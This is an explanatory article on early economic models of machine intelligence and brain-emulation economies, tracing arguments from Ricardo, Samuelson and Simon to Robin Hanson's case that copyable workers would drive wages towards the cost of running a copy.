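# Early economic models of machine intelligence and brain-emulation economies

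## What a machine worker is in economic terms

From the 1990s to 2016 a few writers, above all the economist Robin Hanson, used ordinary economic theory to try to work out what would happen to output, wages and population once factories could make workers. They studied machine intelligence, meaning a machine, however it is built, that can do jobs that until then only people could do. They concluded that the number of machine workers would grow very fast and that wages would eventually fall towards the cost of running a machine, while the world economy doubled in months or years instead of decades. Most of the tools they used are taught in introductory economics courses.

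### Production and pay

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The one Hanson used, and the one most students meet first, is the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. With two inputs, labour L and capital K (buildings, tools, roads and so on), it might look like this:

Y = A · L^(2/3) · K^(1/3)

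Y is output and A is the general level of technology. An economy that makes only bread, with 1,000 bakers, 1,000 ovens and A equal to 1, produces 1,000 loaves an hour. One more baker raises output by about two-thirds of a loaf an hour. Economists call this extra output the marginal product of labour, and in a Cobb-Douglas economy it always equals the exponent on labour times output per worker.

Competition pushes the hourly wage to the same figure. If bakers earn only half a loaf, any bakery can profit by hiring another, so bakeries bid against each other and the wage rises. At a wage of one loaf, a bakery loses a third of a loaf on its last hire and lets people go. The wage settles at two-thirds of a loaf, and since one baker is as good as another, all of them earn it. The total wage bill is then about 667 loaves, and by the same reasoning the owners of the ovens collect the other 333. So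 the exponent on an input is also the fraction of output that goes to pay for it, which economists call its product share. Two-thirds is realistic for labour, since Hanson put wages at about two-thirds of all income in rich countries in the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*.

The payments use up all the bread because the two exponents add up to one. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* makes the cautious assumption that they add up to less than one, so doubling every input yields less than double the output. Some output is then left over after every input has received its marginal product, and each input's exponent is only a lower bound on its share.

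Product shares also limit how much improving one input can raise total output. Doubling the effectiveness of an input with a 5% share raises output by about 3.5%, while doubling the effectiveness of labour, which has a two-thirds share, raises it by 59%. This is consistent with Hanson's argument in IEEE Spectrum that even radical nanotechnology would not transform economic growth, since it would mainly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, then less than 10% of the American economy. A replacement for human labour would have a much larger effect.

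Suppose the number of bakers now grows eightfold, to 8,000, while the number of ovens stays at 1,000. Output rises only fourfold, to 4,000 loaves, and the wage falls from two-thirds of a loaf to one-third. This is an example of diminishing returns, where each additional unit of an input adds less output than the one before if the other inputs stay fixed. If the number of ovens also grows eightfold, the wage returns to two-thirds of a loaf. Plentiful labour lowers wages only to the extent that it grows faster than the other inputs, and much of the later argument about machine workers is about whether it would.

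### Substitutes and complements

If the original 1,000 bakers get 7,000 more ovens, output doubles and so does the wage, to one and a third loaves. Ovens are a complement to bakers, an input that makes another input more valuable. Machines that can each do everything a baker does are substitutes, inputs that replace another input, and in the formula they add to L instead of K. If the economy acquires 7,000 of these machines instead of the ovens, the wage halves, exactly as it did when the extra bakers were human.

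Hanson's growth model makes the same distinction. It splits labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is the work of people and U is machine labour, the work of machines that can take a human worker's place, counted in the same units. Ordinary computers get a separate term with its own exponent, where they raise wages as ovens do. A machine worker is therefore a machine that belongs in L. It need not look like a person or be conscious. An economy can grow richer while wages fall. With 7,000 machine bakers, the bread economy makes four times as many loaves as before, but the human bakers' total pay falls from 667 loaves to 333. The rest goes to whoever owns the ovens and collects the machines' wages.

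Most real machines are substitutes and complements at once. Hanson's example is the mass-produced car of the 1920s. A machine on the assembly line did work that a person would otherwise have done by hand, and for that job it was a substitute. But it also helped to turn out cars in great numbers, so a good design now paid off across many more sales, and the pay of designers and machinists went up. Saddle makers and stable hands lost out. (Theirs is a looser case of substitution than the assembly worker's. No machine took up saddle-making; a machine-made product drew away the customers.)

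Hanson drew a general rule from cases like this one. Tasks in an economy mostly complement one another. Designing a product well, for example, is worth more when someone also builds and sells it well. But within any single task, people and machines are substitutes. Wages can therefore rise or fall as machines improve, depending on how many tasks the machines take over and how much they add to the value of the remaining tasks. Hanson thought in 2008 that the gains to complementary work had so far outweighed the losses, but that nothing guaranteed this would continue. Economists had worried about the same possibility since David Ricardo wrote on machinery in 1821.

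### Malthusian population

A production function takes the number of workers as given. In 1798, the English economist Thomas Malthus proposed a theory of what determines it. When people have more than they need, they raise more surviving children and the population grows. More people on the same land means less output for each, and the population stops growing once income per head has fallen to subsistence, the level at which parents just replace themselves. A better plough therefore raises farmers' incomes only until there are enough additional farmers to bring incomes back down to subsistence.

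Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, express the Malthusian argument in a few lines of algebra. In their model, every adult spends a fixed fraction s of income y on children, and each child has one parent and costs c to raise. Each adult therefore has sy/c children. The population is steady when that number is one, so income settles at y = c/s. This income does not depend on the level of technology, which affects only the size of the population. Ashraf and Galor also tested the idea by comparing societies across the world between the years 1 and 1500. Better land and more advanced technology were associated with denser populations but had no statistically detectable effect on income per head. Income data for those centuries are scarce, so the finding about income is less certain than the one about population density.

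The theory holds only if higher incomes make the population grow faster, and if extra workers run into diminishing returns because another input, such as land in farming, stays fixed.

In rich countries, higher incomes stopped leading to more births. Galor (2025), in *Unified Growth Theory*, attributes this to education. As technology advanced after the Industrial Revolution, schooling became worth paying for, so parents spent more on each child and eventually had far fewer children. Technological progress could then raise incomes without population growth cancelling the gain, and world income per head is now about fourteen times what it was two centuries ago. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average number of children per woman fell from 2.84 in 1970 to 1.40 in 2024, according to the OECD's *Fertility rates*. A population needs about 2.1 to hold steady, and the OECD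 reports that Israel is the only member above that. The decline has since spread well beyond rich countries. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), judge that humanity is now likely below the replacement rate for the first time.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) called Europe's low birth rates a temporary aberration, arguing on Darwinian grounds that people who want large families will eventually outnumber those who do not. But he thought this selection takes many generations, which is too slow to keep up with a modern economy.

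Hanson pointed out that a copy of a machine worker needs no upbringing or training, so the number of such workers could grow as fast as factories could build the hardware and someone could pay for it. Schooling, a major reason human children are expensive, becomes a one-off cost because one trained worker can be copied many times. In 2008 he guessed that the first machine of this kind might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. The decision to make another would depend largely on whether its earnings covered its cost. High wages would therefore lead to more workers, restoring a link between income and population growth that rich countries have lost.

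Under the formula y = c/s, income settles at a level proportional to the cost of a new person. For a farming family, that cost was mostly food and did not change much, but for a machine worker it is largely the price of computer hardware. That price had been falling for decades when Hanson wrote, so the wage floor would fall too. In his growth model of 1998 to 2001, wages fall along with the price of computers.

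Diminishing returns apply less readily to machine workers than to farmers. The supply of land is fixed, but factories and power stations can multiply along with the workers who use them, and in the bread economy that was enough to restore the wage. Copying alone ties the wage to the cost of making one more copy. Whether that wage is low, and whether it keeps falling, depends on what a copy costs and which other inputs stay scarce.

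### Two routes to a machine worker

The early authors considered two ways to build such a worker. The first was artificial intelligence in the usual sense, a system that engineers design. This includes today's systems that learn from data as well as hand-written programs. The second was to copy a brain. Hanson compared this to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer without rewriting it. A programmer can do this without understanding how the program works.

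An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to behave and work as that person would. Hanson called it an upload in 1994 and later an em. To make one, engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record each part of each neuron and how the parts connect. They would also need a model of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Then they would run the complete model on a sufficiently powerful computer.

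In *Whole Brain Emulation*, the standard technical account, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes behind them. They hypothesise that emulating a brain requires complete low-level data on it and the local rules by which its state changes, but little understanding of why it is organised as it is. They describe emulation as a technology that so far exists only in theory.

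Hanson expected brain copying to arrive first. In 1994, after nine years of AI research, he had the impression that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest design problems, though he conceded that many AI researchers disagreed. In 2008 he still guessed that emulation offered the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) uses the same equations for emulations and AIs. When he announced the paper to an internet mailing list, he described its subject as "uploads or AIs". The difference between the two matters more for the details of the forecasts. An emulation would have a person's skills and wants, so it makes sense to ask what wage it would accept. Its abilities would also be close to human ones in nearly every occupation, so it could enter many of them at about the same time. An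 engineered AI might be superb at some jobs and useless at others, and it might want nothing at all. Hanson thought his conclusions about wages would be much the same whether machine minds were property, debtors or free.

### The main texts

- 1994: *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson's essay in the magazine *Extropy* on what would follow if brain copying came before human-level AI.
- 1998 to 2001: *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the formal growth model. Hanson announced it on 30 September 1998, and the final version is Hanson (2001).
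- 2000: *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, on past accelerations in world output. Hanson, in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, dates an earlier version to September 1998.
- 2008: *Economics of the Singularity*, Hanson's summary of the argument for an audience of engineers. Sandberg and Bostrom's technical roadmap came out the same year.
- 2016: *The Age of Em*, a book from Oxford University Press in which Hanson describes a whole society of emulated workers.

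## Economists and engineers on machines replacing labour, 1821 to 1998

### Ricardo's farmer

In 1821, Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, first published in 1817. In it he took back an opinion he had held since he first studied economics, that a labour-saving machine was good for everyone, apart from the trouble of moving workers and capital between trades. He had reasoned that if better machines quadrupled the output of stockings and people wanted only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs, but the owner of the capital that had paid them would use it to hire people to make something else. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think the textile industry probably changed his mind. Cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, yet the real wages of cotton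 weavers did not rise for decades.

Ricardo's new point was that building a machine can use up the capital used to pay workers. He imagined a capitalist who farms and also manufactures necessities. The man has £7,000 in buildings and tools, and £13,000 in food and necessities that go to his workers as wages. Each year they produce goods worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 of this, a profit of 10% on his capital of £20,000, and keeps £13,000 for the next year's wages. One year, he sets half his workers to building a machine.

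| | Ordinary year | Year of building the machine | Every year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit, which the capitalist consumes | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

At the end of the year spent building the machine, the capitalist's buildings, remaining stock and new machine (worth £7,500) still add up to £20,000. But he can now pay only £5,500 in wages, so he must dismiss more than half of his workers. In later years the machine and the smaller workforce produce just enough to replace those wages and give him his usual profit.

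Ricardo called total output the gross produce, and the part that goes to the owners of land and capital the net produce. Owners care about the net produce, but the number of people an economy can employ depends on the gross produce. A machine can raise the net produce while lowering the gross produce. When this happens, the population is too large for the funds that employ it, and workers sink into poverty. Ricardo concluded that workers who feared machinery were not simply prejudiced or mistaken.

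The farmer makes £2,000 with or without the machine, so it is not obvious why he would adopt it. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, worked out what else has to be true for the figures to hold. One possibility is that the machine suits only some of the better land. A farmer who is first to use it there expects an extra profit, but once it is in general use the landlords collect the gain as higher rent. The rate of profit stays at 10% because it depends on the worst land in use, where the machine does not help. Their reconstruction also assumes at first that everyone consumes only corn. If landlords instead spend their rent on a luxury that workers make without machinery, they create new jobs, and once the extra rent passes £8,250 a year these outnumber the jobs lost. Freni and Salvadori think the strong assumptions mainly serve to isolate the harmful case, and that needing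 them does not make the case rare.

Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He wrote that he had supposed a sudden invention to make the principle clear. In practice, he argued, inventions come gradually, and owners mostly pay for them out of new savings instead of diverting capital from wages. Cheaper goods also make it easier to save, so the fund that employs workers soon grows back. He thought a country that discouraged machines would only drive its capital abroad.

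Another of his cases is closer to a machine worker. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that the food of fifty of them would keep horses that yield a larger crop, so he replaces those fifty with horses. Here even the gross produce can rise while the demand for labour falls, because the horses do the men's work and eat the food that would have been their wages.

### Samuelson's robot

In *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988), the American economist Paul Samuelson returned to the problem with a robot that lasts for one period and does exactly one man's work. He concluded, as Ricardo had, that machinery can lower both wages and output, even in a competitive economy where everyone who wants work at the going wage finds it.

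On a hypothetical farm, a hundred workers each earn the subsistence wage of one sack of grain a year. They produce 150 sacks, which leaves 50 for the owners of land and capital. Someone then invents a robot that costs 0.9 sacks to make, lasts a year and can fill half the jobs. No employer will pay a person more than 0.9 sacks for those jobs. The displaced workers compete for the other fifty jobs and push the wage there below one sack as well. Because wages are now below subsistence, the population shrinks until fifty workers remain, each earning one sack again. The farm still produces 150 sacks, of which 45 go into making robots, 50 to wages and 55 to the owners. The net produce has risen from 50 to 55, while the gross produce, counted as the sum of everyone's income, has fallen from 150 to 105.

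The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell believed that in an efficient economy an invention worth adopting could not reduce total output. Samuelson used his robot to show that Wicksell was wrong.

Samuelson kept Ricardo's assumption that population adjusts until wages return to subsistence, which no longer describes rich countries. But wages can fall even without this assumption. Hoon (2019), in *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines*, put the one-man robot into a modern growth model with a constant human population. Owners can convert ordinary machines into robots and back, and they do so until both earn the same return. That fixes the number of ordinary machines per worker, counting robots as workers. As the economy saves and grows, owners add robots in step with machines, so humans never get more machines each to work with. Their wage falls permanently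 when the robots arrive. In Hoon's other case, where robots multiply what each person can do, wages keep rising.

### Leisure and the fate of the horse

John Maynard Keynes was more optimistic in a 1930 essay on the economic prospects of his generation's grandchildren. He worried about a temporary "technological unemployment", with jobs disappearing faster than new technology created them (Akst, 2013, *Automation Anxiety*). But he thought science and compound interest would eventually give people enough. An economy that grows 2% a year is about seven times larger after a century. People's remaining problem would be how to use their leisure "to live wisely and agreeably and well" (quoted in Nordhaus, 2017, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*). Nordhaus adds that, with the century nearly over, people show no sign of having had enough of either goods or leisure.

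In that passage Keynes treats mankind as one man living on his savings. A person who has lost a job and owns nothing also has leisure, but receives none of the compound interest.

The economist Wassily Leontief, who published *The Distribution of Work and Income* in 1982, compared human workers to farm horses, whose role tractors first reduced and then ended. Hanson counts Leontief and Keynes among the few famous economists who expected machines to replace most human labour eventually. Working for less could not have saved the horses, because once a tractor ploughed a field for less than the price of a horse's feed, farmers had no reason to keep the horse. The horses' earlier history gave no warning of this. According to Hanson, computer and robotics researchers liked to point out that technology first made horses more useful, by giving them carriages to pull, and only later replaced them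 with cars.

Nils Nilsson of the research institute SRI set out two views of AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984). The first likens it to electronics or control engineering, which raised productivity and moved people into different jobs. Nilsson thought this underrated AI. On the second view, machines will eventually do anything that people can do, so a growing economy may well create new work, but machines can do that work too. This answered the usual reassurance that new jobs have always replaced old ones. Nilsson also saw that whether an employer automates a job depends largely on the relative cost of a person and a machine, but he did not model how that cost and human wages would change together.

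### Simon's case for rising wages

Herbert Simon expected as much of computers as Nilsson did but drew the opposite conclusion about wages. He was both a pioneer of AI and a leading economist, which Nordhaus calls a unique combination in this debate. His main statement is *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), which expands a 1960 book. In passages that Nordhaus quotes, Simon called himself a "technological radical" and believed that in his own time "computers will be able to do anything a man can do". Yet he expected only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated" rise in productivity.

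Simon also began with horses. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), which works through the book's argument, explains that for him the important fact about horses was that their supply soon fell when demand did. The number of people does not fall when employers need less labour, so he treated the supply of labour as fixed and asked what would happen to wages.

His economy makes one good, which people can either eat or use as capital. To make one unit of it, a firm needs a_L hours of labour at a wage w, and a_K units of the good as capital. Capital costs 1 + r per unit, because the firm has to return what it borrowed with interest at the rate r. If the price of the good is 1, and competition leaves no profit beyond the interest on capital, then cost equals price:

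(1 + r)·a_K + w·a_L = 1

Economists call this the factor price frontier. For a given technique, it lists every combination of wage and interest rate that the economy can pay.

Suppose a unit of output requires 0.5 units of capital (a_K) and 0.45 units of labour (a_L), and interest is 10%. Capital then costs 0.55 per unit of output, which leaves 0.45 for labour, so the wage is 1. An inventor finds a way to use a fifth less labour, which lowers a_L to 0.36. At the old wage and interest rate, a unit now costs 0.91 to make and sells for 1. Firms expand, bidding against each other for workers and capital until the cost is back up to 1. Since the new technique needs less labour and no more capital, this can only happen if the wage or the interest rate rises. The same is true of any innovation worth adopting. One of the two may fall, but not both, which, as Nordhaus notes, rules out an economy in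 which workers grow poorer while the rate of profit declines.

This does not settle whether the wage or the interest rate will rise. Simon argued that people save more when interest is high, so extra capital soon brings the rate back down, whereas nothing increases the supply of workers. If interest returns to 10%, the wage in the example rises to 1.25. If the innovation had saved capital instead, cutting a_K to 0.4, the wage would have risen to about 1.24. Labour receives the whole gain in both cases.

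Simon did see one way for technology to lower wages. An innovation might save a great deal of labour but need so much more capital that capital became scarce and interest rose sharply. For example, a technique with a_K at 0.7 and a_L at 0.15 costs 0.92 at the original wage and interest rate, so firms adopt it. If interest stays at 10%, the wage rises to 1.53, but if interest climbs to 25%, the wage falls to 0.83. The effect on wages therefore depends on how readily saving responds. In a comment on the Digitopoly piece, the economist Ben Moll reports that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo overturn Simon's result by making capital less than perfectly responsive. A 2019 paper by Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning prompted the piece. They had rediscovered Simon's result in a more general form without knowing of his book, and they find that average wages rise if investment goods become cheaper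 relative to consumer goods.

Nordhaus objects to a different step. Simon also assumed that capital's share of national income would stay nearly constant, and so concluded that almost all of the gain in productivity would go to labour. Nordhaus calls this a mistake because it leaves out the case where capital becomes much more productive and its share rises. With the last technique, for example, labour's share of the cost falls from 45% to 23% even though interest stays at 10%. Output per hour of work triples, but the wage rises by only about half.

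Simon could still be right that wages would rise, even if he was wrong about shares. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that a falling labour share can raise wages in a competitive economy if the share starts above a certain level. They estimate that the share is above that level in all twelve industrialised countries they examined, and that its decline accounts for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

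Simon's forecast that computers will be able to do anything a person can is harder to fit into his theory. If it is right, there will at some point be a technique that needs no labour. If that technique has an a_K of 0.8, it costs 0.88 when interest is 10%, so firms adopt it and interest rises to 25%. People who still work with the original technique can then earn only 0.83. More saving does not bring interest back down this time, because all the new capital can go into more factories without workers, at the same 25%. If the automatic factory later gets cheaper, with an a_K of 0.6, interest rises to 67% and the wage falls to 0.37. Hoon's model also produces a permanently higher interest rate and a permanently lower wage. Simon's result depended on human labour being the only input that saving could not increase, which is no longer true once a machine can do any job.

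Simon had another reason not to expect mass unemployment, which *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) finds in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. People and computers have different comparative advantages, so it makes economic sense to assign each to the work where its relative advantage is greatest, even if computers are better at everything. This is a good argument that people will have something to do, but it does not establish what they will earn. An employer who can cheaply get another computer will not pay a person more than the computer costs for the same work.

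The public argument over the book was mostly about abundance and jobs. In a 1966 review, the economist Robert Heilbroner thought automation would eventually bring either unemployment or a glut of goods. Simon replied in The New York Review of Books that fifty years of rapid technical progress had moved workers out of farming and manufacturing without leaving them unemployed. American unemployment was below 4% and falling. He took this as evidence that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs. He also thought scarcity would remain the real economic problem for his own generation and the next. He saw no difficulty in spending the average incomes he had forecast: $14,000 a year in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046, the figure that alarmed Heilbroner.

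Those figures double every twenty years, or grow about 3.5% a year. Nordhaus doubts that such steady growth is compatible with Simon's view of computers. He argues that if computers could do everything people do, productivity would probably accelerate greatly. Simon's evidence on employment came from decades in which machines did a limited range of jobs, so it could not show what would happen once machines did nearly all jobs.

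### The engineers' forecasts

In 1965, the mathematician Irving John Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones. This would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

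Unlike Simon, Good had a reason to expect acceleration. But his definition covers ability, not cost. A machine could outperform every engineer and still replace none of them if it cost more to run than they earned. The speed of the intelligence explosion would also depend on what a better machine needs besides a better design, such as factories, energy and time for experiments. Good's argument, as Nordhaus quotes it, does not address these.

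In *Mind Children* (1988) and later work, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted when an affordable computer would match the brain's computing capacity. He estimated that capacity partly by comparing the retina with programs that perform similar image processing and scaling up to the whole brain, then extrapolated the long decline in computer prices. By 1998 this method pointed to the 2020s, and Hanson describes 2025 as a favourite date among people who thought hardware was the main obstacle. If computer prices halve every two years, an error of a factor of a hundred in the brain estimate shifts the date by only about thirteen years. The prediction could be much further off if the main obstacle is software, since a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program that does what a brain does.

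An economist could not have inferred much about growth even from a correct date for Moravec's milestone. Nordhaus objects that progress in computing has to be weighted by how much computing is worth to the economy, which also needs labour, energy and materials. He puts the share of computers in 2000 at about 2%, and doubling an input with that share raises output by only about 1.4%. The milestone would matter far more if computers could by then do people's jobs. Whether anyone used them for this would depend on what they cost compared with human wages, and who gained would depend on who owned them, but a forecast based on computing power covers neither wages nor ownership.

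### The missing model

When Hanson surveyed the subject for his 1998 paper, he found plenty of dispute over whether machines had so far complemented or replaced people, but very little research on what continued progress towards machine intelligence would do. He cited the 1977 edition of Simon's book for the standard view that machines would go on complementing people. The forecasts of Leontief and Nilsson contradicted that view. Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads had made its case only in prose.

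Both camps could point to real machines. But nobody had yet built a growth model in which computers both complemented and replaced people, computer prices fell every year, and employers gave each job to whichever was cheaper, a human or a machine. Without such a model, nobody could calculate how long wages would rise or how far they would fall afterwards.

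## Why copying workers would push wages towards the cost of running a copy

The wage argument in Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* rests on five assumptions:

1. An extra copy of a trained mind costs little more than its hardware.
2. Someone will make another copy whenever the job pays more than the copy costs.
3. At least a few capable minds will accept work at a wage close to that cost.
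4. Copies compete with each other for jobs, and employers compete too, instead of agreeing on a price.
5. No authority can limit copying everywhere.

Under these assumptions, making more copies is profitable whenever the wage exceeds the cost of running one, and the extra copies push the wage down. The wage stops falling when another copy would no longer earn enough to cover its hardware, energy and upkeep.

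Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who is already an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson supposes that she is indifferent to having a double and agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. If lawyers earn well above the least she would live on, the copy can borrow the price of its own brain and body and still be glad to exist while it repays the loan. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, so copying continues until lawyers' pay is near the lowest wage that any one such upload will accept. By then there are more lawyers, many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of the profession may be copies of the same lawyer.

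Occupations without any trained uploads would hold out for longer, but a copy could borrow to learn the trade if the pay was high enough. In an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson later split the wage for each type of job into three parts:

wage = hardware and running cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two good workers to compete

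If training a worker costs $1 million and the trained worker is copied a million times, each copy must earn only $1 more to cover the cost. If the economy can employ only twenty workers with that skill, each must earn $50,000 more.

Hanson expected uploads to take over some jobs sooner than others. Early uploads might have only crude hands and eyes, so programmers would face competition before janitors. People also learn most jobs largely by working alongside colleagues, which limits how fast any workplace can absorb newcomers.

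### How much copying it would take

Suppose, for illustration, that people earn $60,000 a year and a copy costs $10,000 a year to run. Copying then stays profitable until the wage has fallen sixfold. If labour receives a quarter of output and all other inputs are fixed, output grows as L^0.25, where L is the amount of labour. The wage is a fixed fraction of output per worker, so it varies as L^0.25 ÷ L, or L^(−0.75). For the wage to fall sixfold, L^0.75 must rise sixfold, which takes 6^(4/3), or about eleven, times as much labour.

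Births could multiply a population by eleven, but at 2% growth a year this would take 120 years. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. If every family had that many children, elevenfold growth would still take roughly half a century.

Now suppose that factories make the workers, starting from one copy and a billion people, and that the number of copies doubles every month, the pace Hanson chose for the whole economy in *The Age of Em*. The copies would reach the necessary 9.9 billion in less than three years. Hardly anyone would notice for the first 23 months, because copies would still be less than 1% of the workforce and the wage would have fallen by less than 1%, with almost the entire drop coming in the last ten months.

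In an Econlib review of the book's weaknesses (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan says he does not believe copies would double every month. He expects zoning rules, scarce resources and any task that ems do badly to slow growth. Even if copies doubled only once a year, the process would take just 33 years, less time than the Hutterites would need.

The example depends much more on what happens to the other inputs. If they grow at half the rate of labour, a sixfold fall in the wage takes about 119 times the labour instead of eleven. If they grow just as fast as labour, the wage does not fall at all, and copying stays profitable until another input runs short. The labour share also matters. If it is two-thirds, as in the bread economy, a sixfold fall takes 216 times the labour even with the other inputs fixed.

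### Subsistence, running cost and quality of life

Hanson describes wages in this world as near subsistence, and readers have taken this to mean several different things.

For a biological person, subsistence is the cost of staying alive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a recent restatement of the wage argument, uses the word in this sense and argues that human wages would fall below subsistence if machines could do every job while some essential inputs remained scarce. The cost of running a machine may be higher or lower than human subsistence. If a person needs $15,000 a year to live, the example's final wage of $10,000 would cover a copy's running cost but would not keep a person alive. If a copy cost $30,000 a year to run, copying would stop at a wage that a person could also live on. Hanson's prediction that people could not survive on their wages therefore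 depends on hardware being cheap. People may also have income other than wages, which is why Caplan, writing for Econlib, could restate Hanson's view as a future in which humans consume far more than subsistence while machines earn only enough to cover their own.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson says ems would earn low wages and be poor, but need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or grime. They would spend their leisure in virtual reality, and even a spectacular virtual world would cost little compared with running an em's brain.

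Caplan asks why employers would not use pain, or the threat of it, to make ems work harder. Hanson answers in the book that employers almost never do this in advanced industrial jobs today, so it probably does not work well. Caplan replies that employers refrain because free workers would quit, and that the Soviet and Nazi labour systems used pain freely on workers who could not quit. His reply is convincing for ems who cannot leave. Hanson himself warned in 1994 that thieves might torture millions of stolen copies into working. How well a copy lives would then depend less on its wage than on whether it is owned or free, which the wage argument does not settle.

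### Which minds would multiply

Hanson conceded that few people who would make productive uploads would work for a bare subsistence wage. He thought this would slow the fall in wages only briefly, because the mix of minds would change.

Suppose that 990 of a thousand uploads refuse to make copies that would earn less than $20,000, while the other ten will accept $11,000. Once the wage drops below $20,000, only the ten keep multiplying. After ten doublings, they and their copies number 10,240, or 91% of the total. The typical worker's view of what makes life worth living is now very different, although no individual has changed their mind. Hanson expected lenders to speed this up by seeking out the capable people with the most extreme and adaptable values, because they would be the most likely to repay.

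This kind of selection would also be more reliable among copies than among people, because a copy starts with exactly the values of its original, while children often reject their parents' values.

The same process would favour minds that can accept a short life. Hanson told io9 that a copy who works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per hour of work as one who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen. Some people would regard ending as death, but others might see it as no worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. Hanson expected copies of the second group to become more numerous.

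He expected ems to keep some comforts rather than end up as poor as possible. Leisure that keeps a worker productive pays for itself, so selection would remove only comforts that do not. A mind that made copies just because it liked company would eventually be outcompeted, because its copies would earn too little to pay for more copies.

Selection directly favours willingness to take the work, which is not quite the same as enjoying life. Caplan expected such selection to produce docile workaholics with little personal life. James Hughes, a bioethicist who criticised the 1994 essay, pointed to a related scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which minds that have discarded everything that gives life meaning outcompete the rest.

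### Legal limits on copying

Hanson and Hughes debated the essay by email in 2006. Hughes thought Hanson had left out politics, and proposed minimum wages, limits on reproduction, and a rule that uploads must spend at least 30% of their computing time on themselves. He argued that if competition favours drudges, society can create rules that favour other traits.

Hanson replied with an example about cheating. Suppose the hardware for an upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100. John Smith, an upload, wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. If he obeys the law, they cost him $1 million a year. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself, they cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and the copies are unlikely to report him. To catch him, inspectors might have to examine every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or know how many workers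 each product should need. They would also have to do this everywhere, or businesses would move to what Hanson called "free wage zones". Hughes agreed that this would take global governance, but he thought surveillance would also get cheaper, just as electronic tracking could make it cheap to catch every speeding driver.

Hanson guessed that regulation could raise upload wages at most tenfold. He supposed an unregulated wage of $1 a year, so he concluded that pay would be very low by today's standards even with regulation. That conclusion depends heavily on the $1 figure. If a copy costs $10,000 a year to run and earns that much without regulation, a tenfold increase brings its wage to $100,000. Expensive hardware would probably also be harder and less profitable to hide. Limits on copying therefore look most workable while copies are still expensive and have little effect on wages.

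Hanson expected the em economy to take off in the few places that welcomed it, and those places to dominate the world soon afterwards, which would be a problem for any country that restricted it alone. Caplan doubts that such places exist, since even the most permissive governments impose many hurdles, especially on technologies that threaten powerful interests.

Participants in *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, looked for a milder rule. One suggested letting people copy themselves freely but making each family of copies support its own members. Another pointed out that an ordinary market already does this. A more elaborate version gave every family a fixed number of votes and a basic income, however many members it had. Families that chose to stay small could then live well. But most minds would probably still belong to the large, poor families,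 and someone would need enough power to stop those families from taking what the small ones owned.

### Control of the best minds

Wages could also stay high if whoever controls the most useful minds limits the number of copies. Hanson's argument needs only a few willing uploads in each trade, but he added in a footnote that there must be enough of them to prevent a conspiracy to keep wages high. This is a serious concern because he also forecast that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs, and a few dozen families of copies could agree on a price far more easily than millions of separate workers could. He expected some families to centralise decisions about copying to recover the cost of training, much as software companies charge more than it costs to make another copy.

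Hanson's later answer was that competition would grow as more people were scanned. The second assumption in the wage passage that Econlib quotes from *The Age of Em* is that ems have not organised to avoid competing with each other. Hanson estimates that by the time companies have scanned 1,000 people for competing ems and found 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. If that cost is $1, a factor of four hardly matters, but in the earlier example it would leave the wage at $40,000, a fall of only a third.

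Some minds might also let anyone copy them. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, called these minds "open source" and argued that other workers could then charge more than them only for additional ability. Suppose an open-source lawyer costs $10,000 a year to run. A family whose lawyers do twice as much work on the same hardware could charge up to $20,000 a year per lawyer. If it charged more, clients would hire two open-source lawyers instead.

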